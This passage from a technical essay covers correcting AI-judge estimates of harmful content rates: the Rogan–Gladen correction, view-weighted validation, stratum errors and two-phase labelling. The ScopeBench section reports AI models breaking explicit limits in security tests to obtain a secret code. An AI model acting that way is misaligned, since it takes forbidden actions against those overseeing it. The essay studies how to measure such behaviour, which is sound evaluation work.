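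This check works less well when harm is rare, because a fall in sensitivity and a rise in specificity can cancel out. When the responses were turned into stories, WildGuard's Se + Sp − 1 fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, yet the corrected harm rate was −5.1% instead of 2%. Comparing the specificities separately would be a better check, if there are enough benign labels to detect a change of a few percentage points.

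## What happens when the correction is used on live data

Pinterest uses a language model as a judge to estimate each day how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for more than a year. The system measures prevalence by views, so a violating image with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as one with a single view.

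The judge reads a daily sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area. An item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from another model. Doubling an item's risk score doubles its chance of being sampled but halves its weight in the estimate, so the oversampling causes no bias. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

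### False positives when violations are rare

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the judge catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The measured prevalence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9%, or 0.19%, which is 90% too high. If the judge caught only half of the violations, it would still overstate prevalence by 50%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this error if the team knows the right error rates. An ordinary validation set may give the wrong rates, because the judge's mistakes can depend on how many people see an item or how risky it looks. To estimate prevalence by views, the team has to average sensitivity over violating views and the false-positive rate over benign views.

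In an invented example, popular items are 10% of benign items but get half of the benign views. The judge wrongly flags 0.2% of popular items and 0.02% of the rest. A validation set that counts every item equally gives a false-positive rate of 0.038%, but the rate weighted by views is 0.11%. With a true prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.20%. Correcting it with the 0.038% false-positive rate lowers it only to 0.18%.

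Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the items for human validation from the same weighted sample and giving them the same weights. This is the same reweighting as before, except that it uses views instead of case counts. It needs no strata because the validation items come from live content.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between judge and human labels is nearly as large as the changes the system is meant to detect. At a measured prevalence of 0.2%, the first threshold is one false positive in 5,000 benign views. With simple random sampling, being confident that the rate was lower would take about 15,000 benign labels without a single false positive. The first threshold also doesn't account for missed violations, which only the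 comparison with human labels would reveal. If the judge caught only half of the violations and its false-positive rate were right at the threshold, the true prevalence would be 1.8 times the measured one.

Pinterest's system uses one sensitivity and one false-positive rate for each policy, but its dashboards also break prevalence down by country, content age and part of the site. A country where the judge makes more false positives will therefore seem to have more violations than it does. Pinterest also keeps its prevalence and error rates confidential, so nobody outside the company can check how much difference the correction makes.

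Published comparisons with human reviewers show that recall can differ widely between judges. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. A team that replaced one model with the other but kept its old error rates would see a large change in estimated prevalence even if its users' behavior stayed the same.

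### A judge that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent is in commercial use, but the conversations they examined came from randomly generated test scenarios. In one batch of 100 conversations, an automated gate meant to catch faulty ones flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as the agent ignoring a customer's confirmation.

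When the judge flags no cases, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the true defect rate. No choice of weights helps, because there are no flags to reweight.

The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

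A team could instead treat the notes as the verdict and correct the rate of notes, but it would first have to measure how accurate the notes are. Many may be false alarms, since 57% of conversations had a note, while two people who independently labelled 80 test conversations found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero can't bound the true rate without human data. That is right for this gate but slightly too strong in general. If human labels had shown that a gate catches 20% of defective conversations, a batch of 100 with no flags would put the defect rate below about 15% with 95% confidence. No such bound is possible if the gate might catch no defective conversations at all, as may be the case for a gate with no connection to the judge.

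For a gate that does flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate what a flag rate of 10% would imply:

| Assumed specificity | Sensitivity 18% | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 95% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

They are right to present these figures as illustrations. Nobody measured the specificity, and if it were 90%, every entry would be zero. The sensitivities are the shares of recurring defect patterns that the gate caught, but the formula needs the share of defective conversations it caught. The test scenarios also contained unusually many of the defects the gate was worst at catching.

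Even when the flag rate is above zero, the flags may not measure the right thing. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121 (31.8%), every time because the agent gave no response. Dividing that flag rate by a sensitivity of 20% would give a defect rate of 159%.

An impossible total like that is easier to spot than the same failure within one stratum of a larger system. If the judge never flags harm in long conversations, for example, that stratum adds nothing to the estimated total, but flags from the other strata keep the total looking reasonable.

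### Correcting only where positives are common

One way to limit false positives is to run the judge only on items that are likely to be positive. The study of police crash reports did this for documented pregnancies, as described earlier. Its numbers show why the method works and what its drawbacks are.

A keyword search selected 6,840 of about five million Texas crash narratives, and a language model confirmed that 5,333 of them described a pregnancy. About 1,500 of the selected narratives did not, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced one or two false positives among them, compared with about 5,000 in the whole collection. The search reduces false positives by leaving far fewer negatives to misclassify, without making the model more accurate.

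The drawback is that the total now depends on the recall of the keyword search. To estimate what the search had missed, *Counting the Uncounted* ran the model on a random sample of 499,306 of the other narratives. The model flagged 45, and of the 42 that people checked and could settle, they confirmed only 14. Scaling up all 45 flags would have implied about 450 missed cases, but the human check reduced the estimate to about 150. Two thirds of the settled flags were wrong even though the model's false-positive rate in this group was only about 0.006%.

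The published estimate is that the keyword search missed 148 of 5,467 cases, so it found 97.3%. The estimate is based on 14 confirmed cases, so by chance alone the true number missed could be between about 80 and 250. The model might also have missed pregnancies that the search missed. Reviewers read 1,446 of the unselected narratives, including all 546 that the model had given a probability of at least 10%, and found no further pregnancies. Even if the model had missed half of the pregnancies that the search missed, the total would rise only to 5,615.

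Harm in chatbot conversations would be much harder to select this way. The letters "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 of the crash narratives, but no single word identifies harassment or manipulation like that. If a filter found only half of the harm, the estimate for the other half would be as imprecise as the one above.

The error rate outside the selected group is also easy to misread. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people checked 4,800 conversations that a language model had called non-toxic and found four toxic ones. The study calls this a false-negative rate of 0.083%, but it is the share of unflagged conversations that are toxic. Sensitivity, the share of toxic conversations that the model flags, also depends on how many conversations it flags. People also checked 200 conversations that the model had called toxic and confirmed 193.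 At those two rates, a model that flagged 1% of all conversations would have caught 92% of the toxic ones, and a model that flagged 0.1% would have caught 54%.

### One judge with two specificities

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, also corrected a judge within one stratum, but on a benchmark rather than live traffic. They gave eight AI models security tests with explicit limits, such as a ban on changing the ownership of a support ticket. Each test contained a secret code that the model could reach only by breaking the limits. In 227 of 1,440 runs the model submitted the code, which proved a violation. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge read the other 1,213 runs and reported violations in 331.

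Here the runs outside the judged stratum are all violations by construction, so the recall of a filter doesn't matter. Everything depends on the judge's accuracy inside the stratum, and two sets of human labels gave very different answers. On 100 runs labelled by five people, the judge's specificity was 65.4%. In an audit of 100 of the runs it had actually judged, reweighted to the real proportions of its verdicts, specificity was 90.5%. Sensitivity was 100% in both. Pooling all eight models gives these results:

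| Specificity used | Violations among judged runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| 90.5% (audit) | 19.7% | 32.3% |
| 65.4% (earlier labels) | −11.2% | 6.3% |

The last figure is lower than the 15.8% of runs with a proven violation. The difference between the two specificities looks like a spectrum effect. Only 26 of the 100 earlier runs stayed within the limits. In eight of the judge's nine false alarms on those 26, one or two of the five labellers also saw a violation. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly used the audit, though only one expert labelled it.

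They then applied the audit's specificity to each model separately. For Trinity Large Thinking, the judge reported violations in 16 of 172 judged runs, or 9.3%. At a specificity of 90.5%, it would flag 9.5% of runs even if none were violations, so the corrected rate is slightly negative and the published estimate sets it to zero. But 72% of the judge's reports were correct in the audit, and if that held for Trinity, 11 or 12 of the 16 would be real. Trinity's overall violation rate is therefore 4.4% if the judge's accuracy is assumed to be the same for every model, and 10.8% if its precision is. The audit included 50 flagged runs across eight models, or about six per model, which is too few to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

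### Errors in the strata themselves

Stratum-wise correction requires knowing each live item's stratum and each stratum's share of traffic (w_k). Chatbots have so much traffic that another model usually has to assign the strata. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), GPT-4o summarised each conversation in one sentence and GPT-4o-mini assigned the summary to one of 15 topics, so details left out of the summary couldn't affect the topic.

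The effect of sorting errors is easiest to see in the three-stratum chatbot from earlier, where explicit requests are 5% of traffic and "everything else" is 80%. Suppose people sorted the validation items correctly, so the measured accuracies are right for the true strata, but a classifier sorts live traffic and makes mistakes unrelated to harm.

| Sorting error | Estimated harm rate, "explicit" (true rate of items placed there) | Estimated harm rate, "everything else" (true rate) | Estimated overall harm rate |
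|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (20%) | 0.5% (0.5%) | 2.0% |
| 5% of everything else goes to explicit | 6.5% (11.3%) | 0.5% (0.5%) | 1.6% |
| 20% of explicit goes to everything else | 20% (20%) | 1.1% (0.7%) | 2.3% |
| Both | 4.9% (10.3%) | 1.2% (0.8%) | 1.9% |

A 5% leak out of the largest stratum nearly doubles the size of the explicit stratum, from 5% to 9% of traffic. Mixing alone would lower the harm rate there to 11.3%, but the corrected estimate is only 6.5%. The correction assumes a 10% false-alarm rate on benign items, while the judge flags only about 1% of the everyday conversations that have leaked in. Leakage the other way makes the estimate for "everything else" too high, because the correction treats nearly all the extra flags there as harm. When both leaks occur, the errors in the total happen to almost cancel, but the stratum estimates are still badly wrong.

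The remedy is to run the same classifier on the validation items and define the strata by its output. The traffic shares are then exact counts, and the measured accuracies apply to the classifier's own strata. But the validation items in each stratum must also contain the same mixture as live traffic. With both leaks, half of the live items in the "explicit" stratum are everyday conversations, and the judge's specificity in that stratum is 95%. If the benign validation items in that stratum are all genuine explicit requests, the measured specificity will still be 90% and the correction will again be biased.

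Sorting mistakes may also be correlated with harm. If a user disguises a dangerous question as homework, the disguise may fool both the topic classifier and the judge. The question then goes into a low-harm stratum unflagged, and the estimated total is too low.

### What developers have published about their traffic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a chatbot's traffic. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

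These categories describe what people use the product for, and most are too broad to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. "Seeking information" would put questions about recipes and questions about poisons in the same stratum. The sample also leaves out banned accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who opted out of sharing messages for training. Some of those groups probably have higher harm rates than average.

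The topic labels are uncertain too. The blog Thoughtful Technologist reports in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the validation used 149 conversations and that human labellers' agreement on topic was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A later independent study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied OpenAI's 24 topics to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its topic classifier read only the first five exchanges, so a conversation that turned to self-harm later would still be labelled with its opening topic.

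A team also can't safely use another product's stratum shares, or its own from a year ago. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while Chatterji and colleagues cite 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. The denominators differ, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Within ChatGPT, the work-related share of messages fell from 47% to 27% between June 2024 and June 2025.

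OpenAI has also published figures for categories much closer to harm. Platformer reports that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report* gives the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent as roughly 0.05%. A team that wants the harm rate per message needs a per-message figure like this one, because the weekly user figures count each person once, however many messages they send.

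Such categories could make useful strata, like the suicide-risk levels discussed earlier. But their shares come from detecting very rare events, so they have the same problem as Pinterest's prevalence. If a detector wrongly marked one ordinary message in 4,000, half of a measured 0.05% share would be false positives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

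The company's benchmark results don't supply the missing information. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports how ChatGPT's models perform on deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". These are the chatbot's error rates, and the accuracy of the judge that grades it would have to be reweighted separately.

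A limited search found no AI developer that has published its judge's accuracy reweighted by stratum to live traffic. The search did not cover the websites of Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, so such figures may exist. The closest equivalent found was Pinterest's view-weighted error rates, which are confidential.

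## Which assumptions can be checked, and how to bound the rest

Stratum-wise correction rests on four assumptions, and unlabelled traffic is a much better check on some of them than on others.

| Assumption | What unlabelled traffic can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The validation set covers every live stratum | The share of traffic in uncovered strata | The harm rate in those strata |
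| Live items are in the right strata | Differences in length, language or vocabulary between a stratum's live and validation items | Whether those differences affect the judge |
| Reviewers apply one labelling standard | Nothing | Everything |
| Se_k and Sp_k are the same in deployment | Flag rates that the validation figures could not produce | Most changes in accuracy |

### What the logs can show

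Coverage can be checked by counting labels, but a stratum needs both harmful and benign labels to count as covered. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated AI agents doing multi-step tasks and split the runs into 48 strata by length, task type and tool use. They required at least five validation labels for success and five for failure in each stratum. On average, 600 labels covered 21% of the runs they wanted to measure, and 4,800 covered 80%.

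The harm rate in an uncovered stratum could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall estimate becomes a range as wide as the uncovered share of traffic. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, successes in the covered strata made up 44.5% of all runs, and the uncovered strata held another 20% of runs. The overall success rate therefore had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%, and the true value was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs to long ones gave 43.1%, which is below that range. A chatbot team with 3% of its traffic in uncovered strata would have to add up to three percentage points to its estimate. If the team could justify an upper limit of 20% on the harm rate in those strata, it would add at most 0.6 points.

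To look for differences within a stratum, a team can train a model to tell live items from validation items. If the model can't tell them apart, the two sets are probably similar. The team learns little if it can, because a harm-rich validation set is meant to differ from live traffic.

To check the labelling standard, the team can mix old validation items into the reviewers' current queue, with the old labels hidden, and count how often the new labels differ. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical methods, describes how giving patients different reference standards that disagree can bias results in either direction. A company would have this problem if specialists reviewed flagged conversations and less strict contractors reviewed the rest. The labelling form can also influence reviewers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*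 (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, acknowledges that its form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls human labels towards that verdict.

The logs provide one weak check on accuracy itself. If the judge flags harmful items more often than benign ones, its flag rate q_k must lie between 1 − Sp_k (the rate if no items were harmful) and Se_k (the rate if all items were harmful). In the fiction and role-play stratum, where sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%, the flag rate must be between 5% and 60%.

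This check mostly catches cases where the judge's specificity on live fiction is higher than the value used in the correction, and it can miss cases where it is lower. Suppose 4% of live fiction is harmful. If specificity is 98%, the judge flags 4.3% of live fiction, which is below the minimum, so the team knows something is wrong. If specificity is 90%, the judge flags 12%, which passes the check, but the corrected harm rate is 12.7%, more than three times the true rate.

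A flag rate outside the range doesn't prove that accuracy has changed, either. In the recommender audit, three of the four corrected rates for the MovieLens catalogue were negative, but the specificity used for that catalogue was estimated from only three labels.

### A failure that no flag rate reveals

Suppose that 80% of the harmful fiction in the validation set is severe and 20% is mild. The judge catches 70% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, so its measured sensitivity is 60%. In live traffic only 30% of harmful fiction is severe, so the true sensitivity is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20%, or 35%. Specificity is still 95% and the true harm rate is 4%.

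The judge now flags 0.04 × 0.35 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 6.2% of live fiction. The correction gives 0.012/0.55, a harm rate of 2.2%, and misses almost half of the harm. A flag rate of 6.2% is comfortably between 5% and 60%. It is also exactly what the judge would produce if sensitivity were still 60% and the harm rate really were 2.2%. Other combinations fit equally well:

| Sensitivity in live fiction | Harm rate that gives a 6.2% flag rate |
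|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 35% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8.0% |

If the severity mix had shifted between months, the estimate would have fallen from 4.0% to 2.2% with no change in the amount of harm, and the team might have credited the drop to a new safety measure.

Some monitoring systems re-run the judge on a fixed set of labelled items and raise an alarm if its agreement with the labels changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that this test shows whether the judge is stable but can't detect errors that new outputs cause. It would raise no alarm here, because the judge still catches 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Enlarging the validation set in the same proportions wouldn't help either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about its own audit of 288 items, where more labels would narrow the interval but wouldn't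 test the assumption linking the audit to its target.

Adding judges looks more promising. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges can determine the harm rate without any human labels if their errors are independent once the stratum and the true label are fixed. Let c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ be the covariances between pairs of verdicts within the stratum, and let T be the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means. Then

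(1 − 2π_k)² / (π_k(1 − π_k)) = T² / (c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃)

The sign of T shows whether the harm rate is above or below one half, provided each judge does better than chance. But hidden differences in severity break the independence assumption, because a mild case that fools one judge will probably fool the others. Ameur and colleagues simulated judges that shared a source of error, and the three-judge estimate was 50.2% when the true value was 52.5%. Allowing for the amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41% to 60%. A team would need outside evidence, such as human labels, to know how much dependence to allow for.

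### Putting ranges on the accuracies

If a team can't defend exact values of Se_k and Sp_k, it can defend ranges and report every harm rate compatible with them. Take the original flag rate for fiction, 7.2%, and suppose sensitivity is between 40% and 70% and specificity between 94% and 96%. The lowest harm rate comes from high sensitivity and low specificity, and the highest from the reverse:

lowest π_k = (0.072 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.94 − 1) = 1.9%

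highest π_k = (0.072 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.96 − 1) = 8.9%

The two-point range for specificity changes the harm rate more than the thirty-point range for sensitivity does. The harm rate runs from 2.2% to 5.7% when specificity varies and sensitivity is fixed at 60%, and from 3.4% to 6.3% when sensitivity varies and specificity is fixed at 95%.

Fiction is 15% of traffic, so its seven-point range adds about one point of uncertainty to the overall harm rate. The "everything else" stratum adds nearly as much uncertainty, despite far tighter ranges, because it is 80% of traffic. It contributes between 0.06 and 0.91 points to the overall rate if sensitivity is between 40% and 60% and specificity is between 98.8% and 99.2%.

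*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies the same approach to early COVID-19 data. It treats test accuracy as unknown and allows that it may vary, and it recommends starting from limits on sensitivity. For a judge used to detect rare harm, limits on specificity usually narrow the bounds more.

Sensitivity and specificity may also be linked. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring a link caused by errors in the reference test makes the bounds on prevalence wider than necessary. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity rose and fell together across the ranges above, the harm rate for fiction would be between 3.5% and 4.8%. But a judge that starts flagging more readily gains sensitivity and loses specificity, and this combination gives the lowest harm rate. A team that doesn't know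 why accuracy might change should keep the wide range.

The ranges must also allow for a change in the cases between validation and deployment. Ranges built from human labels alone, like those of Shen and colleagues, reflect only sampling error. With 500 harmful validation items and a measured sensitivity of 60%, such a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%, but the true sensitivity in the hidden-severity example was 35%.

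Reviewers' severity labels give a safer range. Sensitivity must lie between 20% and 70% for any mixture of severe and mild fiction, so a flag rate of 6.2% means a harm rate between 1.8% and 8.0%. This range is wide but includes the true rate of 4%.

### When the overall harm rate is known

Sometimes a team knows the overall harm rate from a separate audit and wants to know how the harm is distributed, or how much of it the judge misses. The exponential-tilt analysis of Steingrimsson and colleagues is designed for this. It assumes that the odds of harm in every stratum differ between validation and live traffic by the same factor, written e^γ. If m_k is the validation harm rate in stratum k, the live rate is

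π_k = e^γ·m_k / (1 + m_k(e^γ − 1))

A known overall harm rate determines γ, because only one value makes Σ w_k·π_k equal to it.

Suppose the team behind the three-stratum chatbot built its validation set from a random sample of traffic, keeping every harmful item and one benign item in twenty. The validation harm rates would be 83% for explicit requests, 45% for fiction and 9% for everything else. An overall live harm rate of 2% gives e^γ = 1/20, and the formula returns the true stratum rates of 20%, 4% and 0.5%.

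Without a known overall rate, the team can try several factors and see what changes:

| Factor e^γ | Overall harm rate | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.6% | 74% |
| 1/20 | 2.0% | 75.5% |
| 1/40 | 1.1% | 76% |

The factor has a large effect on the harm rate and almost none on the overall sensitivity, so in this example the analysis gives a good estimate of the share of harm the judge catches but a poor estimate of how much harm there is.

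The formula fails if the team enriched different strata by different amounts. If half of the items in every stratum are harmful, it assigns all three strata the same 2% harm rate, even though the overall rate is right. This mistake would be visible in the logs, because the judge would flag 11.7% of explicit requests if only 2% were harmful, but it flags 27%. Hidden differences in severity would still be a problem, because the method requires the judge's accuracy within each broad stratum to be stable.

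### Predicting a population left out

A company often has several labelled sets, from different months, languages or versions of its chatbot. It can use them to find out how well stratum accuracies carry over:

1. Set one population aside, and estimate Se_k and Sp_k from the others.
2. Weight these by the case mix of harmful and benign items in the population left out, which its labels provide. This predicts its pooled sensitivity and specificity.
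3. Compare the predictions with the measured values, both overall and within each stratum, since errors in different strata can cancel.
4. Hide the labels, correct the flag rates stratum by stratum, and compare the resulting harm rate with the labelled one.
5. Repeat for every population.

If live fiction, with its milder harm, were one of these populations, the sensitivity predicted in step 3 would be 60% and the measured sensitivity would be 35%. Fifty harmful items would be enough to show that gap clearly, because the standard error of the measured value would be about 7 points. With ten items it would be 15 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. The prediction errors from all the rounds also give a realistic width for the ranges in the previous calculation.

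Passing this test makes stable accuracy more plausible but doesn't prove it. Steingrimsson and colleagues make the same point about estimates transported from several medical studies. If the estimates disagree, at least one assumption is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Even if they agree, the assumptions may not hold in the target population. Live traffic could differ from every labelled set in the same way, for instance if all the sets contain too much blatant harm.

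Published results of such tests are discouraging, though most concern a single correction without strata. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest. In the same analysis, correcting each agent's success rate with the judges' accuracies on the other agents gave errors ranging from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Run length is an obvious stratum to try, but these figures don't show that length alone makes the judges miss more successes.

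Li tested successive versions of coding agents on 250 software issues, using automated tests as the reference. Three judges decided whether each agent's code change solved the issue. Correcting the new version's results with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase may be noise, which the correction magnifies. But all three judges failed a test of whether their error rates were the same across agents when the issue and the outcome were the same. Stratifying by task would not have fixed this problem, because a single issue is about as fine a stratum as anyone could define. The judges were also more likely to accept a failed solution if it came from a more capable agent.

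### Labelling live traffic

To detect the hidden change in severity, a team needs human labels on live items. Landesberg and Narayan test their calibration by taking a small labelled sample from each system they want to evaluate and checking whether the average gap between the label and the calibrated prediction is zero. The calibration passed for three ordinary variants of a chatbot and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, where the average gap was −0.31. The labels in that experiment came from GPT-5, not from people. If the test fails, their rule is to recalibrate or report no absolute figure.

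In the fiction example, the correction predicts a harm rate of 2.2%, but the true rate is 4%. A random sample of 300 live conversations would contain about 12 harmful ones, when the team expected six or seven. A standard significance test would detect that difference only about 40% of the time with 300 conversations, and about 90% of the time with 1,000.

Simple random sampling takes about 1,250 labels to find 50 harmful items at a harm rate of 4%, and 10,000 at 0.5%. Labelling only the items the judge flags would take fewer labels, but the judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 100%.

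The remedy is two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the team records the stratum and verdict of every live item. In the second, it samples items for human review, with known probabilities, from each combination of stratum and verdict, including some unflagged items. It then weights each labelled item by one over its probability of selection.

Suppose there are 150,000 live fiction conversations, of which the judge flags 9,300. The team labels 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged ones at random:

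| Verdict | Live items | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Each labelled item represents | Estimated harmful live items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,300 | 500 | about 113 | 18.6 | 2,100 |
| Not flagged | 140,700 | 1,500 | about 42 | 93.8 | 3,900 |

The total is 6,000 harmful conversations (4.0%), of which the judge flagged 2,100 (35%). Both percentages are right on average, and neither depends on the validation set.

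Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few cases can change the weighted estimate substantially when the unflagged group yields few positives. In their invented example, doctors scan 500 patients and find 100 scans abnormal. They biopsy 75 of those patients and find disease in 50, then biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity appears to be 91%, but after weighting it is 57%. If the doctors had found disease in two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans instead of five, the weighted sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%.

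In "Everything else", only about one unflagged conversation in 400 is harmful, so 1,500 labels would find about four. A risk score from another model can be used to sample the more suspicious unflagged items more often. Dobi and colleagues, who use such a score at Pinterest, add a small constant to its contribution so that every item keeps some chance of selection. In their simulation, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. An outdated score also widened the interval but caused no noticeable bias.

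Ameur and colleagues recommend making each item's chance of being labelled proportional to √(m(1 − m)), subject to a minimum, where m is the probability that an item with that stratum and verdict is harmful. They first estimate m from a random pilot. For live fiction, the rule assigns about one label in seven to flagged items, and about 1,700 labels then give the same precision as 2,000 drawn at random. The saving is modest because this judge misses most of the harm.

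They also combine the labels with a model's predictions:

π = (1/n) Σ [ m(V) + (R/φ(V))·(y − m(V)) ]

Here n is the number of live items, V is an item's features and verdict, φ is the item's probability of being selected for labelling, R is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise, and y is the label. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the team set the selection probabilities itself. The model must not use an item's own label to predict it. In the 48-stratum simulation, correcting stratum by stratum gave an average error of 19 points with 600 validation labels and 8 points with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the target runs and using this formula kept the error at about 2 points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many target runs there were, so the two methods' label counts can't be compared.

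Checking the result repeatedly during an audit makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. In one set of simulations, 95% intervals were recalculated after every item, and all the intervals in a run contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. A team that wants to stop as soon as the interval looks decisive needs a method designed for repeated checks, which gives wider intervals.

Fresh labels can also be used to fit a regression. *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results* (Valle, Tucker Lima and colleagues, 2015) describes a Bayesian model that jointly estimates who is infected and how the test's sensitivity and specificity depend on patients' characteristics. It requires a reference test on a random subset of the people under study, so it needs no accuracy figures from elsewhere. In malaria data from the Brazilian Amazon, the estimated sensitivity of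 microscopy depended strongly on how long people had lived in the region. The paper's simulations, with 200 of 2,000 people in the subset, kept accuracy constant, so they don't show how well the model estimates accuracy when it varies. For an AI judge, the model could share information between strata with few labels, but only for features that the team records.

### If the team has fresh labels, why transport anything?

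The 1,000 random labels needed to expose the error in fiction would by themselves give an estimated harm rate of 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. With those labels, the team no longer needs Se_k and Sp_k from the validation set. The judge's verdicts on the same traffic may add little precision to the estimate. When Li combined judge verdicts with 80 labelled tasks to compare two agent versions, the confidence interval narrowed by only 5%.

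This objection is right for a single estimate of the harm rate, but weaker for a figure the team has to produce every day. An audit of live traffic measures the judge's accuracy on the real mix of cases, and the team can apply that accuracy to the flag rates of the following weeks. The team still has to assume that the mix within each stratum doesn't change before the next audit, but that is more plausible than assuming that deliberate attacks on the chatbot resemble the harm its ordinary users encounter.

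The objection also applies less to sensitivity than to the harm rate. A few hundred random labels can show that harm in the "everything else" stratum is rare, but it would take 10,000 to find 50 harmful conversations there and measure how many the judge misses. Few teams will label that many, so most will have to estimate sensitivity in such a stratum from an enriched set and report a range.
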